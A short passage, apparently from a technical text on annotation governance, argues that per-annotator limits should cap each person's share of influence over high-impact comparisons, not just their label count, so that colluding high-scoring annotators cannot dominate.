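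Limits per annotator should restrict influence as well as the number of labels. A limit of 200 labels holds one person to 2% of a 10,000-label budget. But if all 200 fall among the top 1,000 comparisons, which carry half the total influence, that person's labels affect 10% of the total. Allowing each annotator only 20 labels in this group reduces the share they can affect through it to 1%. Such a limit is most necessary when a policy sends more work to the highest-scoring annotators, since colluders can score well.
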